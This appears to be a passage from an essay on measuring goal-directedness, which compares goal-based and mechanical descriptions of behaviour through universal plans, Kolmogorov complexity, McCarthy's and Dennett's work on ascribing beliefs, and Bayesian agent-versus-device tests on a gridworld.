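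The claim that the reward function is succinct is less secure. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) list it as a presupposition of the field, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, say only that the reward function is usually much more succinct than the policy, especially in planning tasks. The comparison also favours the reward function by leaving out the length of the world model and planner it needs to produce behaviour. Ng and Russell were talking about defining a task, which a reward function can do on its own.

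### The dispute over universal plans

Computer scientists argued about the size of reaction tables in the late 1980s. In classical planning, a program started from one initial state and worked out one sequence of actions, which could become useless if something unexpected happened. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, gave his planner only a goal condition and a description of the available actions. From these it built a "universal plan", with a suitable reaction for every situation it anticipated. In one example, a baby knocked down the blocks that a robot was trying to stack, and the robot could look up its next action whatever the baby had done.

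Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, objected that such plans would in general be far too large. He defined a universal plan as an arbitrary function from situations to actions, and worked out how big a circuit would have to be to compute one. If a robot has n independent yes-or-no sensors, it can meet 2ⁿ situations. If it also has a separate on-off output for each of its a actions, then

- number of universal plans = (2ᵃ)^(2ⁿ)
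- number of circuits with g gates ≤ 16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a)

The second formula holds because there are 16 types of gate with two inputs, and each of the 2g gate inputs and a outputs can take its signal from any of the g gates or n sensors. For there to be as many circuits as plans, g must grow roughly as fast as 2ⁿ. The formulas imply that, with a single output, almost every plan needs more than 30,000 gates for 20 sensors and more than 15 billion for 40.

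Ginsberg gave the example of stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", a problem with more than 9! = 362,880 possible situations. He also saw little reason to expect real tasks to be simpler than arbitrary functions. In chess, moving one piece a single square can call for a completely different reply, so the entries for similar positions may have little in common. The wall with a movable gap has the same effect on the grid. Ginsberg did not deny that a robot could store responses to all reasonably likely situations, but he thought it would have to work out what to do in the others at the time.

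Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the counting argument covers only arbitrary functions. The same reasoning would make vision impossible, since an arbitrary function of the pixels in an image also needs an exponentially large circuit. Real tasks have structure that a small circuit can exploit. To show this, he spent a day writing Blockhead, a program that copies a stack of lettered blocks. Its control circuit has 152 gates, and he ran it on a problem with 45 blocks, which can be arranged in 45! (about 10⁵⁶) ways.

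Blockhead manages this by ignoring almost all of the scene. Its simulated visual system keeps a few markers on the scene, which the circuit moves. One marker stays on the block to be copied, a second goes to a block with the same letter, and a third goes to the top of any pile on that block. Blockhead moves the pile to the table one block at a time, adds the matching block to the new stack, moves the first marker up one block and starts again. It does this whichever blocks are in the pile, so it treats vast numbers of arrangements alike.

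The figure of 152 gates leaves out the visual system, which can find a block with a given letter anywhere in the scene in one operation. Ginsberg had already complained that Nils Nilsson's earlier solution to the fruitcake problem relied on sensors designed to supply most of the answer. Chapman argued in his defence that, apart from recognising letters, human vision seems to offer the same operations for any task. That makes the sensors less suspicious, but a full description of Blockhead must still include them. Blockhead is also an automaton, because it remembers where its markers are from one step to the next. Chapman gave internal state as one of two reasons why the counting argument does not apply to such systems.

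Blockhead has a short description even though it has no world model and never plans. So anyone who wants to show that a goal saves space has to compare it with the best available procedure as well as with the table.

Schoppers defended universal plans on different grounds. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989) described them as stores of reactions that use more space to save time, and described Ginsberg's position as the extreme of saving space. His later paper, *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (1994), challenged the size estimate for assuming that the sensors are independent of each other. N blocks have about Nᴺ possible states, but the universal plans he had built grew only in proportion to N³. For nine blocks, Nᴺ is about 387 million and N³ is 729. The plans were smaller because their instructions used variables. For example, "if x is on top of the block you need, put x on the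 table" covers every block that x might be.

By then, Ginsberg, Chapman and Schoppers disagreed less than the titles of their papers suggest. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), Ginsberg thought all three distinguished plans that specify an action for every situation from plans that store the results of earlier planning for some situations. He objected to the first kind.

### Small plans, fast plans

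Chapman and Schoppers had shown that some universal plans are small, but nobody had settled whether all planning problems have small ones. In *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, Jonsson and Bäckström (1996) proved that the answer depends on how much time the robot has for each decision. They required a universal plan to reach the goal eventually from every state where that is possible. They counted a plan as small if its size grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and as fast if the time for each decision is limited in the same way. They proved that some families of planning problems have no universal plans that are both small and fast unless the "polynomial hierarchy" collapses, which would refute a widely held conjecture in complexity theory.

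The problem becomes easy if the program can be either very large or very slow. An enormous table, arranged so that the robot checks one fact at a time, gives a fast answer. A general planner, which takes the goal and the description of the actions as inputs, is small and has the same length for every problem, but it may be very slow. Using a short goal description therefore takes more computing time than using a table, and some problems probably require a large amount of either time or space.

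Jonsson and Bäckström add that their small planner must find shortest plans. If it accepts any plan that works and replans after each step, it can go back and forth for ever. For example, the robot on the grid might plan a route through the cell to its left, step there, and then plan a new route back through the cell it came from. Each plan would reach the target, but the robot never follows one to the end. Including the words "by the shortest path" in the goal prevents this.

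Later work has looked for tasks that do have small, fast policies. Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues (2023), in *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?*, studied neural networks that take the current state and a goal as input and produce the next action. They measure a problem's difficulty by its "width", roughly the number of earlier results a planner has to protect while it works on the next step. For instance, to clear block B when block A is on top of it, a robot first makes sure that nothing is on A, then empties its hand without putting anything on A, and then lifts A off. It has to protect only one earlier result at a time.

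In block stacking, the width stays the same however many blocks there are, and simple policies exist that work for any number. In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes into place, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Mao and colleagues think it unlikely that any network of fixed size can solve Sokoban in general. These findings give some support to both sides of the older dispute, because Chapman and Schoppers had chosen a kind of problem that does have short reactive solutions, and Ginsberg was right that other problems probably do not.

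### AlphaGo's policy network

Some systems react at once but can still be described much more briefly by their goal than by their mechanism. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a 2016 program that played the board game Go by combining a neural network that proposes moves with a search through possible continuations. The network plays at a high level even without the search, when it receives a position and produces a move. A mechanical description of the network would consist mostly of a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas its goal, to win at Go, takes a few words to state.

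The network's weights already take far less space than an explicit table. A Go board has 361 points, and each is empty, black or white, so a table could need up to 3³⁶¹ entries, or about 10¹⁷². The goal is far shorter still, but it describes the network less exactly. An observer who combined it with the rules of Go and a perfect planner would predict perfect play, which no computer could work out by going through every continuation. The network sometimes makes mistakes, and to predict those, or which of several good moves it will choose, the observer needs the weights or something equally detailed.

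A weaker human opponent could still use the goal to predict the network's play. The opponent would expect to lose, and would not expect the network to throw away a winning position for no reason. These predictions are correct most of the time, and the opponent can make them without knowing any of the weights. They can also be correct if the network does no planning. The description treats the network as a planner, but the network may produce its moves in quite a different way.

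### The shortest program for a policy

The examples so far compare a goal with particular tables, rules and networks. To tell whether goals are shorter than mechanical descriptions in general, we need a measure of length that does not depend on how cleverly somebody wrote the description. The usual choice is Kolmogorov complexity, K(object), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the object in some fixed programming language. A million alternating zeros and ones have a low K, because a one-line program prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a K of about a million, since no program that produces them is much shorter than a list of the flips.

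Applied to a goal description, this gives a bound:

K(policy) ≤ K(goal) + K(world model) + K(planner) + constant

The shortest programs for the goal, the world model and the planner, together with a few lines that run the planner on the goal and the model, form a program for the policy. The shortest program for the policy is therefore no longer than those three programs plus the added lines. These lines are the same for every policy, so their length is a constant.

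A complete goal description is therefore a program for the policy, and it can be shorter than the shortest program by at most a constant. For the robot among blocked cells, the goal description takes about 2,400 bits, so there is also a mechanical description of about that length, the program that numbers the cells. The policy is not complicated, and the table takes 6 × 10³³ bits because a table is a wasteful way to write it down.

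The bound allows the policy to be much simpler than its goal description, as with the 640-bit rule on the open grid. Armstrong and Mindermann use the same reasoning to argue that any planner and reward function that produce a policy must together be at least about as complex as the policy. Some pairs that merely restate the policy, such as those with a reward for doing whatever the system does anyway, also come close to this minimum.

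Small differences in K mean little because they depend on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann note that changing the language alters complexities by at most a constant, the length of a translator from one language to the other. This constant can be arbitrarily large. In a language with a built-in command for shortest paths, the robot's goal description might well be shorter than the 640-bit rule. But no ordinary change of language would offset the difference between a few thousand bits and 10³³.

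Ginsberg's counting argument applies to goals too. The robot on the open grid has 4⁹⁹⁰⁰ = 2¹⁹⁸⁰⁰ possible tables, but there are fewer than 2²⁴⁰¹ descriptions of 2,400 bits or less, so at most one table in 2¹⁷³⁹⁹ can have a description that short, whether or not the description mentions a goal. Ginsberg saw that his argument might also count against planning, since a computer that runs a planner is also a collection of gates. He answered that people do manage to figure out what to do, and that a machine might copy their methods, provided that the environment behaves predictably. Chapman has a similar reason for thinking that reactive systems can be small. Most conceivable behaviour has no short description, and the rest has one because of some regularity, which a goal, a rule or an automaton may be able to express.

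### When the saving is real

Stating a goal takes far less space than listing situations or states one by one, as engineers' state diagrams for automata do. If the robot sees the layout only once, at the start, and has to remember it, its state diagram needs up to 2⁹⁸ states for the layouts alone, far more than the 4⁸ in Arbib's example. A program would store the layout as 98 bits, so the goal saves space compared with the diagram, but not compared with every description of the mechanism.

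The saving in length can also be real when computing time counts. The bound on K ignores time, so it allows a mechanical description to contain a planner that runs for centuries. Orseau and colleagues consider an interpreter, a program that can run any agent. If computing time is ignored, the description of an agent as a device is longer than its description as an agent by at most the length of the interpreter. Counting computing time greatly weakens this guarantee. A system that has to answer quickly may need a long list of weights or reactions, as Jonsson and Bäckström's theorem implies for some problems, even though its goal can be stated briefly. But the observer's planning also takes time. Orseau and colleagues warn that if planning time is counted for devices but not for agents, everything may look like an agent.

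The most common case is probably an observer who already has the world model and the planner. Suppose a warehouse has one fixed layout of 100 cells, and each robot always goes to the same target. A table for one robot has 99 entries, or 198 bits. The planner takes 2,400 bits and the layout another 100, so the table is much shorter for a single robot. Each further robot adds 198 bits if it is described by a table, but only the seven bits that name its target if the observer uses the planner. With 14 or more robots, the goals, planner and layout together take fewer bits than the tables. A warehouse worker who already knows the layout and how to find a short route needs only the seven bits, even for the first robot.

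## What a goal tells an observer who cannot see the internal state

The warehouse worker knows the layout and can find a short route, but cannot see the robot's memory. Nelson pointed out that even a complete transition table may not be enough to predict what a device does next if its current state is hidden. An observer who knows the device's goal can still predict the outcome. For example, someone who missed the rat's last turn in the maze cannot predict its next one, but if they know that the rat wants its reward and has learned the maze, they can predict that it will get the reward.

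McCarthy came to the problem of hidden states from the practical side, while trying to work out how to build an intelligent machine.

### Two automata, one for the brain and one for the world

In 1948 McCarthy, then a graduate student, attended a symposium in California where mathematicians and psychologists compared computers with brains. He began to plan a model of two interacting finite automata, one representing a brain and the other its environment. At Princeton the next year he described the idea to John von Neumann, who told him to write it up. McCarthy instead gave it up, because he had decided that two automata might reproduce a person's behaviour accurately and still lack the structure to represent what the person knows.

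Suppose we learn that Anna knows John's telephone number. If Anna is an automaton, this narrows down her current state, but a vast number of states remain possible, and nothing in her transition table identifies them as a group. To pick them out, we would first have to discover how she stores telephone numbers.

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish two ways in which a representation can be adequate. It is *metaphysically adequate* if the world could have that form without contradicting the facts that interest us. Representing the world as particles with forces between them is adequate in this way, as is representing it as a system of interacting automata. A representation is *epistemologically adequate* for a person or machine that can use it in practice to express the facts it actually has. Representations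 based on particles or automata cannot be used in practice to express "John is at home" or "dogs chase cats". Ordinary language can express these facts, but not what people know about how to recognise a particular face.

McCarthy and Hayes list several problems with describing a person as an automaton. A person can handle any object in a room, so the automaton would need a signal line to every object. It would also need an enormous number of states, perhaps 2 to the power 10¹⁰, to represent what someone knows. That number alone need not rule out the description, since a program could store the current state in 10¹⁰ bits, or 1.25 gigabytes. They consider it more serious that we never know a person well enough to list the internal states, a problem that more storage does not solve.

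### Six reasons for ascribing beliefs to a known program

Nobody has a person's wiring diagram. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* considers a case that looks much less favourable to talk of beliefs and goals, a computer program whose complete listing we possess. The listing determines what the program does in any environment, and we could find out by simulating the two together. McCarthy nevertheless gives six reasons for ascribing beliefs and goals to the program:

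1. We usually cannot observe the program's current state, and beliefs and goals may be the easiest way to express what we can find out about it.
2. A simulation may be a billion times too slow, or we may not know the environment's starting conditions or laws. We may still be able to work out the effects of a belief without any computer.
3. Beliefs may let us derive general statements about the program that no finite number of simulations could establish.
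4. The beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than the details of the listing.
5. They are probably close to what the designer had in mind, which makes errors easier to find.
6. The difference between this program and another, real or hypothetical, may be easiest to state as a difference in belief.

McCarthy calls all six reasons epistemological because they concern the limits on what we can learn and work out. The second reason by itself rules out many simulations, since one that runs a billion times slower than real time would take about 32 years to simulate one second of behaviour.

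The third reason supports ascribing goals more than ascribing beliefs. We can prove that the program that numbers the cells of a grid finds a shortest path on a grid of any size, which no number of trial runs would establish. The proof uses only the program's code and doesn't require us to ascribe beliefs to the robot. The goal is what we prove, that the robot always reaches its target by a shortest path.

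### Using beliefs to find a fault

McCarthy's example of a house that overheated because of a stuck valve illustrates both the fifth and sixth reasons. The heating system "couldn't" stop the hot water, but McCarthy saw no reason to ascribe to it the knowledge that it couldn't, so it could neither report the failure nor adapt to it. The household adapted by turning off the whole system, letting the house cool, and then letting both parts warm up together. The system was physically capable of doing the same, but it lacked information about whether its actions had succeeded. McCarthy suggests that a better system would have this information.

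McCarthy also considers a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut. The furnace no longer responds to the temperature, so a description of the whole system's inputs and outputs would not show that part of it still works. McCarthy would still say that the thermostat knows whether the room is too cold, because this may help someone fix the system. The repairer can then leave the thermometer alone and look for a fault further along.

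His other example is a time-sharing system, a program that divides one computer among many users. Such systems often stayed in use for years, and the people who corrected them were often not the original authors. If a user complains that the system will not run a program, McCarthy suggests four things that the system might believe. He does not spell out how to test them, but simple tests are easy to think of:

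| What the system may believe | A possible test |
|---|---|
| The user does not want to run anything | Send the request again by another route |
| The user has just had a turn | Try when nobody else is waiting |
| The user's quota has run out | Raise the quota |
| The program needs something unavailable | Submit a program with no special needs |

The repairer can run all of these tests without knowing where the system stores its information. If a test suggests that the system has a false belief, the repairer then has to inspect the program, but only enough to find how it represents that belief and what made the belief false.

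"Has a zero in the quota record" is more exact than "believes that the quota has run out", but only someone who has already found the record can use it. Before finding it, the repairer can identify the four beliefs that might explain the fault by asking what a system that shares out a computer has to keep track of. This works best for faults that fit the design. If damaged memory made the system skip every third request, none of the four beliefs would explain it, and the repairer would have to trace the mechanism.

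### Robots that know all of their physics

With a program or a heating system, someone with enough time could trace the mechanism. McCarthy's most ambitious argument concerns observers who know the laws of their world exactly and still cannot use them to predict one another. They live in the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. This is a grid of cells, each of them on or off, which all change together at every tick:

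- an "off" cell turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on
- an "on" cell stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on
- every other cell is off at the next tick

Conway and Gosper showed that some arrangements of cells form computers that can run any program and make copies of themselves. McCarthy imagines several of these computers, which he calls Life robots, programmed to study their world, communicate, and pursue goals with and against one another.

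In one respect the robots are better placed than human scientists, because each can know the whole of their physics, which is the rule above. Each can also have a complete record of how their world began. McCarthy lets the robots read the same strip of cells both as a description of the world and as a description of the strip, so the record does not have to contain a separate description of itself, then a description of that description, and so on without end.

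A robot can use the rule and the record to recompute any amount of its world's history. But the simulation runs more slowly than the world, so the robot can never catch up with the present or predict the future. McCarthy argues that no method can overcome this for every configuration, because a robot could use such a method to predict its own next action and then do something else, making the prediction false. He writes that the detailed proof would resemble the proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

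Some configurations can still be easy to predict. A "glider" is a group of five cells that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four ticks. After four million ticks it will have moved a million cells, provided it meets nothing on the way.

McCarthy uses the example to support a claim he makes "without any idea of how to give a mathematical proof". He claims that to succeed among the others, a robot will need programs that ascribe purposes and beliefs to them. It will have to predict their reactions by assuming that they act in ways they believe will achieve their goals.

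The missing proof matters because the earlier steps rule out only a general shortcut through the physics. A robot might still manage with a list of its rivals' habits, such as "it retreats when a glider comes from the left". Predictions from goals can also fail, since a robot that works out what its rivals expect can do something different. McCarthy's claim is most plausible for robots that plan. Small, distant changes can reverse a planner's best move, as with the robot among blocked cells, and a list of its reactions then becomes unmanageably long.

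A robot cannot derive its rivals' psychology from Life's rule alone. Large squares of Life cells can serve as the basic cells of any other cellular automaton, so the same rule allows endlessly many kinds of robot. McCarthy suggests that a robot could start with the right psychology built in, or learn it from experience and pass it on to others. The robot might also derive the psychology from the rule and the record of the initial state, or discover by experiment how robots are made.

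Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) uses a Game of Life configuration that plays chess against itself to show how much work an observer can save by describing a system in terms of its goal. William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing computer of the kind needed would take about 10¹³ cells. By Dennett's rough figures, predicting the next move from the rule alone would require about 10¹⁸ single-cell updates. An observer who knows which groups of cells stand for which chess moves can instead predict it by looking for White's best move.

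This observer can see the whole state, cell by cell. The exact description is useless here only because working through it would take too long. To predict from the goal instead, the observer first has to guess that the cells are running a chess program and learn to read the moves. The prediction may still fail if the program plays badly or if stray cells drift in and break the machine.

### Would a perfect physicist need goals?

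All these arguments depend on the observer's limitations, which raises a philosophical objection. Dennett wrote in 1971 that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict it. If usefulness is the ground for ascribing beliefs, the same machine might have beliefs for one observer and none for a cleverer one. The philosopher Robert Nozick illustrated the objection with Martians who understand us as well as engineers understand thermostats. They can predict everything that happens on Wall Street by following the particles, without needing to think of anybody as wanting or believing anything. It would seem, then, that people have no beliefs from the Martians' point of view.

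In *True Believers*, Dennett replies that we are free to choose whether to use the intentional stance, but that how well it works is an objective fact. Suppose the Martians watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and they predict every movement of his fingers on the telephone and every vibration of his vocal cords. Countless other movements, even by another person, would have placed the same order and had about the same effect on the market. Dennett thinks that Martians who do not see this have missed a real pattern, although they have made no false prediction.

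Dennett also imagines a contest between a Martian and a human. Both hear Mrs Gardner answer a telephone call from someone who is coming home with the boss within the hour. She asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will arrive within an hour and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The human's success looks like magic to the Martian, which reaches the same prediction only after calculating, among much else, that the car will brake at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision.

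Dennett admits that this story has a flaw, because a Martian who competes against a human is already treating the human as someone with beliefs and a wish to win. Dennett suggests disguising the human as a Martian, but concludes more broadly that intelligent beings cannot avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves and their fellows.

His reply answers the charge that a pattern exists only in the observer's mind, but it does not make the pattern equally useful to everyone. The Martians can predict the closing price of General Motors without knowing that anybody placed an order. They need the pattern to work out what would have happened if the broker had used another telephone or sent a colleague, without recalculating the whole of Wall Street for each case. McCarthy separates legitimacy from usefulness from the start. He calls ascribing a belief to a machine *legitimate* if it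 expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and *useful* if it helps us to understand, predict, repair or improve the machine.

### When a pattern is real

*Real Patterns* gives a test for whether a pattern exists. Dennett's example is a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, so five black bars appear. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, while a rule such as "ten black, ten white, and repeat" takes far fewer. On Dennett's account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone can come up with that description.

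He then adds noise, which reverses some of the dots. An exact description now has to include the exceptions. If the noise reverses a proportion p of the dots at random, the best code for marking them needs about

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)] bits.

Listing the exceptions takes about 73 bits if the noise reverses one dot in a hundred, and about 730 if it reverses a quarter of them. In the second case the pattern still passes Dennett's test, but the saving is less than a fifth. When the noise reverses half the dots, the exceptions take all 900 bits and no pattern remains.

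A description can be much shorter if it does not have to get every dot right. Someone who bets on the next dot using only "black and white bars, with a quarter of the dots wrong" will be right three times out of four. Dennett imagines two people who bet in this way. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise and gets his error rate down to 5%. Brown has to work harder for each prediction, so Jones can make more bets, and both may get rich. Which of them has the better description depends on how much money they lose on each error and how much work each prediction takes.

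A goal describes behaviour in the same way, with slips and irrational acts as the noise. Dennett's test is easy to pass, however, because it compares a description with the raw data rather than with the shortest program for the policy. That program is never much longer than the goal description and may be shorter. A goal that passes the test captures some real regularity, but a rule or an automaton might capture the same regularity in fewer bits. The philosopher Martínez and a co-author have since based a similar test on conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something when given other information as input.

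### What a description by goals leaves out

McCarthy also says that when we ascribe mental structure to people, or goals to a society, we get "highly incomplete systems". Observations and laws at that level cannot fully predict behaviour at that level, even if everything at the lower levels is deterministic. A programmer who works in a high-level language, by contrast, can ignore the computer's circuits completely, because the values of the program's variables determine what the program will do.

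*Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence* states the principle behind such predictions as "It does what it thinks will achieve its goals". The principle can apply to a machine that stores no sentences and whose beliefs are only implicit in its state. The article cites earlier discussions of the principle, including one by Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, who turned the idea into a proposal about how to describe computers.

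Engineers describe a computer at several levels, including its circuits, its logic and its program. At each of these levels, a full specification and the starting conditions determine what the system does. In 1980 Newell proposed a level above the program, the "knowledge level". Here the system is an agent with a body, some knowledge, some goals and a set of possible actions, and it chooses actions that, according to its knowledge, will attain its goals. The description leaves out how the agent stores and retrieves its knowledge, and sets no limit on how much it can hold.

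Newell thought the knowledge level was as real as the other levels, not just a point of view. But he called it an approximation that might not cover all of a system's behaviour, with no guarantee of how much it would cover, and held that a description of an intelligent system also needs the program level. The child who forgets the carry in 47 + 15 shows why. At the knowledge level, the child knows how to add and wants the right answer, so we predict 62. Suppes's two-state automaton can explain the mistake, but the knowledge level can't, because nothing in it corresponds to holding a carry in memory.

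Predictions from goals are also less specific. Dennett concedes that they cannot give a stock trader's exact purchases, though they may make us confident that the trader will not buy shares in utilities today. He estimates that in chess the intentional stance usually rules out only about 90% of the legal moves. But this vagueness has advantages, because a prediction that two people will arrive with a bottle of wine remains correct whichever roads they take.

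Ascribing too much causes a different kind of error. McCarthy thought Dennett had credited chess programs with more beliefs than they had. The programs of the 1970s had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general, and they could not represent the idea that a certain pawn was weak and an opponent might exploit it. An opponent who assumed they understood such weaknesses would expect them to guard against dangers they did not detect.

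McCarthy expected good ascriptions to be nearly unique, but Dennett did not think they had to be. In *Real Patterns*, he describes two observers who interpret a woman called Ella differently. Their predictions mostly agree and are mostly right, yet one may predict that Ella will kill herself while the other does not. If she does, the second observer can treat the failure as noise within the expected error rate, just as the first does after wrongly predicting that she would order the lobster. Dennett grants that enough detail about the moments before her death would have favoured the first observer's prediction, and that still more detail might have done so earlier. But to use that detail, both observers would have had to stop predicting from her beliefs and desires and examine the mechanism.

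## Calculating which description fits observed behaviour better

Dennett's two observers of Ella can each dismiss their failed predictions as noise, which makes it hard to say who understands her better. A stricter test would have each observer give a probability for every action in advance, and then compare how well they predicted. Orseau and colleagues apply this test to descriptions of a system as a device (an input-output mapping) or an agent (an optimiser). They calculate the probability that the system is an agent, given only its inputs and outputs.

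### Two mixtures and Bayes' rule

Before a whole class of devices can make predictions, someone has to decide how much weight each device gets. Orseau and colleagues use a mixture, which is a weighted average over all the devices they allow:

P(outputs | device) = sum over all devices of (weight × probability that this device gives these outputs)

The weights add up to 1, and every probability takes the observed inputs as given. Agents have their own mixture, with one member for each possible goal. The two mixtures start with equal prior probabilities of one half, which cancel out in Bayes' rule:

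P(agent | behaviour) = P(outputs | agent) / (P(outputs | agent) + P(outputs | device))

Each mixture's probabilities for everything the system might have done sum to 1. A class that could explain almost any behaviour can therefore give only a little probability to what actually happened, so the calculation penalises complicated descriptions without counting their characters.

### A triangle among four balloons

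Orseau and colleagues tried this on a grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta) in fixed places. A triangle moves one cell at a time in any of four directions, along a path the experimenter chooses.

A device sees only what kind of cell is directly ahead (a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons) and remembers its last move. That makes 6 × 4 = 24 situations with four possible moves in each, and so 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, deterministic tables. Like Suppes's rat, such a device is a small automaton whose internal state is its last move. Orseau and colleagues also allow devices to depart from their tables at random. Averaging over all of them gives a simple rule for predicting the next move:

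probability of a move = (times it has followed this situation + 1) / (times this situation has occurred + 4)

When a situation first occurs, each move has a probability of 1/4. If the triangle goes left, the probability of "left" rises to 2/5 the next time that situation occurs, then to 3/6 if it goes left again, and so on.

The agents have four possible goals, one for each balloon, with equal weights. For each goal, a planner with a full map of the grid computes the best moves from every cell. The agent takes a best move with probability 1 − ε, choosing evenly between ties, and otherwise makes one of the other moves. The error rate ε is unknown, so the mixture averages over every value from 0 to 1.

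Orseau and colleagues report the negative log likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a mixture assigned to the whole path, so lower values indicate a better fit. For the straight route to a balloon, the value is 18.16 for the device mixture and 11.31 for the agent mixture. The difference is 6.85, so the odds are e^6.85, or about 940 to 1, in favour of an agent. Describing this route by a goal therefore takes about ten fewer bits than describing it by devices.

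| Path | Devices | Agents | Odds, starting from even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles, 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | almost 300 million to 1 for a device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | about 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Slow route to the blue balloon, 66 steps | 83.53 | 72.04 | about 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Turning whenever a wall is ahead | 20.09 | 45.55 | about 110 billion to 1 for a device |
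| Random moves, 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | about 12 to 1 for a device |

The odds for wall-following are calculated from the two log-likelihoods, which differ by 25.46. The paper prints 17.24 for the corresponding posterior, which doesn't match the log-likelihoods. Using 17.24 would reduce the odds to about 30 million to 1, still overwhelmingly in favour of a device.

Guessing gives each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 and scores ln 4, or 1.39, per step. That comes to 34.7 for the 25 steps of circling, so the agents did worse than guessing. The devices did much better because a tight circle involves only four situations, each always followed by the same move.

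For the slow route, guessing would score 91.5. The triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, and the fastest path takes 36, yet the evidence for an agent is stronger than in the direct run to the magenta balloon. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the detours. A longer path also provides more evidence.

On the random path, guessing would score 138.6, which is better than both mixtures. The calculation still gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, because it assumes that the triangle must be one or the other. This high probability therefore does not mean that any device describes the behaviour well. An observer has to check the likelihoods to find that out.

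### Changing goals halfway

In another test, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. No single goal explains the whole path. Agents with one fixed goal score 92.14 and devices score 64.49. Lower scores are better, and the difference makes a device about a trillion times more probable than such an agent.

People often change their minds on the way, so Orseau and colleagues also tried agents that can switch goals. The chance of switching at step t is 1/(t + 1), so it falls over time. With switching allowed, the agents' score drops to 30.30, and the odds become roughly 700 trillion to 1 in favour of an agent. The calculation assigns a high probability to the new target only once the triangle has entered the corridor that leads to it.

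When the agent keeps to one goal, the penalty for allowing switches is at most ln(t + 1), or about 4.2 after 66 steps, so it seems reasonable to include them. Both calculations use the same path, yet changing one assumption about how agents behave reversed odds of a trillion to one. Large odds in this method mean that one set of assumptions predicts much better than another, but a set that was left out might predict better than either.

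### What the verdicts depend on

The prior probabilities matter most when the path is short. An observer who initially believes that only one such triangle in 10,000 is an agent would still favour a device, by about 11 to 1, after seeing the straight run to the magenta balloon. The odds for circling or wall-following are so large that such a prior would hardly matter.

The result depends on which goals are included. Adding goals reduces the weight of each. If there were N equally likely goals instead of four, the magenta balloon's weight would fall from 1/4 to 1/N, and the odds of 940 to 1 would fall to even at about 3,800 goals, provided that none of the extra goals fitted the path as well. Leaving goals out risks omitting one that fits the behaviour. Orseau and colleagues remark that one might be tempted to say the wall-follower "wants to avoid walls", but that it seems to lose its agency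 once we have the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". That may be so, but their calculation did not test it. Avoiding walls is not one of the four goals, so the calculation showed only that a simple reaction describes the path better than a search for one of four balloons does.

The comparison is also uneven, because the agents' planner is given a map of the whole grid without any penalty, while the devices use only one cell and one previous move. A richer class of devices would not necessarily fit the behaviour better more often, since a larger table takes longer to learn.

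Suppose the devices could see which cell they were in. Suppose also that a triangle always takes the same 25-step route to a balloon, that it never visits a cell twice on the way, and that at ten of the steps another move would have been equally good. The formulas above then give these scores:

| Number of runs | Devices that see their own cell | Agents with four goals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.7 | 11.6 |
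| 30 | 215.1 | 216.0 |
| 100 | 302.1 | 702.4 |

On the first run every cell is new, so the devices predict no better than chance. After 30 runs the two descriptions fit equally well, and after 100 the devices fit far better. The agents are assumed to choose at random between equally good moves, so under their mixture each run remains as unpredictable as ten coin tosses, while the devices come to predict the route the triangle always takes. A goal thus predicts better when the situation is new, but a detailed table can overtake it when the same situation keeps recurring. The observer could improve the goal's predictions by adding a preference for this particular route, but that would make the description longer.

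More internal state could also help devices by letting an automaton follow one table for the first half of a path and another for the second, just as the switching agent follows one goal and then another. Orseau and colleagues let only the agents switch, which probably accounts for some of the 700 trillion to 1 ratio.

The devices could include every program, each weighted by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. Orseau and colleagues discuss this option but did not run it. As with the bound on K, the devices could then fall behind the goal by at most the length of an interpreter, but this limit is too loose to be much use for short paths. An interpreter of 2,400 bits, the length of the grid planner written in Python, would be far larger than the goal's ten-bit lead on the straight route.

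### Comparing a goal with random choice

We can also measure how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does, rather than comparing the goal with a mechanical rule. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) does this with a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. In the paper's example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese to its left or right, each equally often. It notices which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time.

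To score the mouse, they first work out what a mouse that wants cheese would do at every level of competence. At each level they assume the most random behaviour that still achieves that rate of success, so as not to build in anything else. For a single choice, this gives

P(action) = exp(β × expected utility of the action) / (sum of the same expression over all actions)

where β measures how reliably the mouse picks the better action. A β of zero means choosing at random, and as β grows the mouse makes fewer mistakes. With a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, β = ln 2 gives a mouse that succeeds 80% of the time. The rest is arithmetic:

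- average log probability from the goal: 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50
- average log probability from random choice: ln 0.5 = −0.69
- score: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

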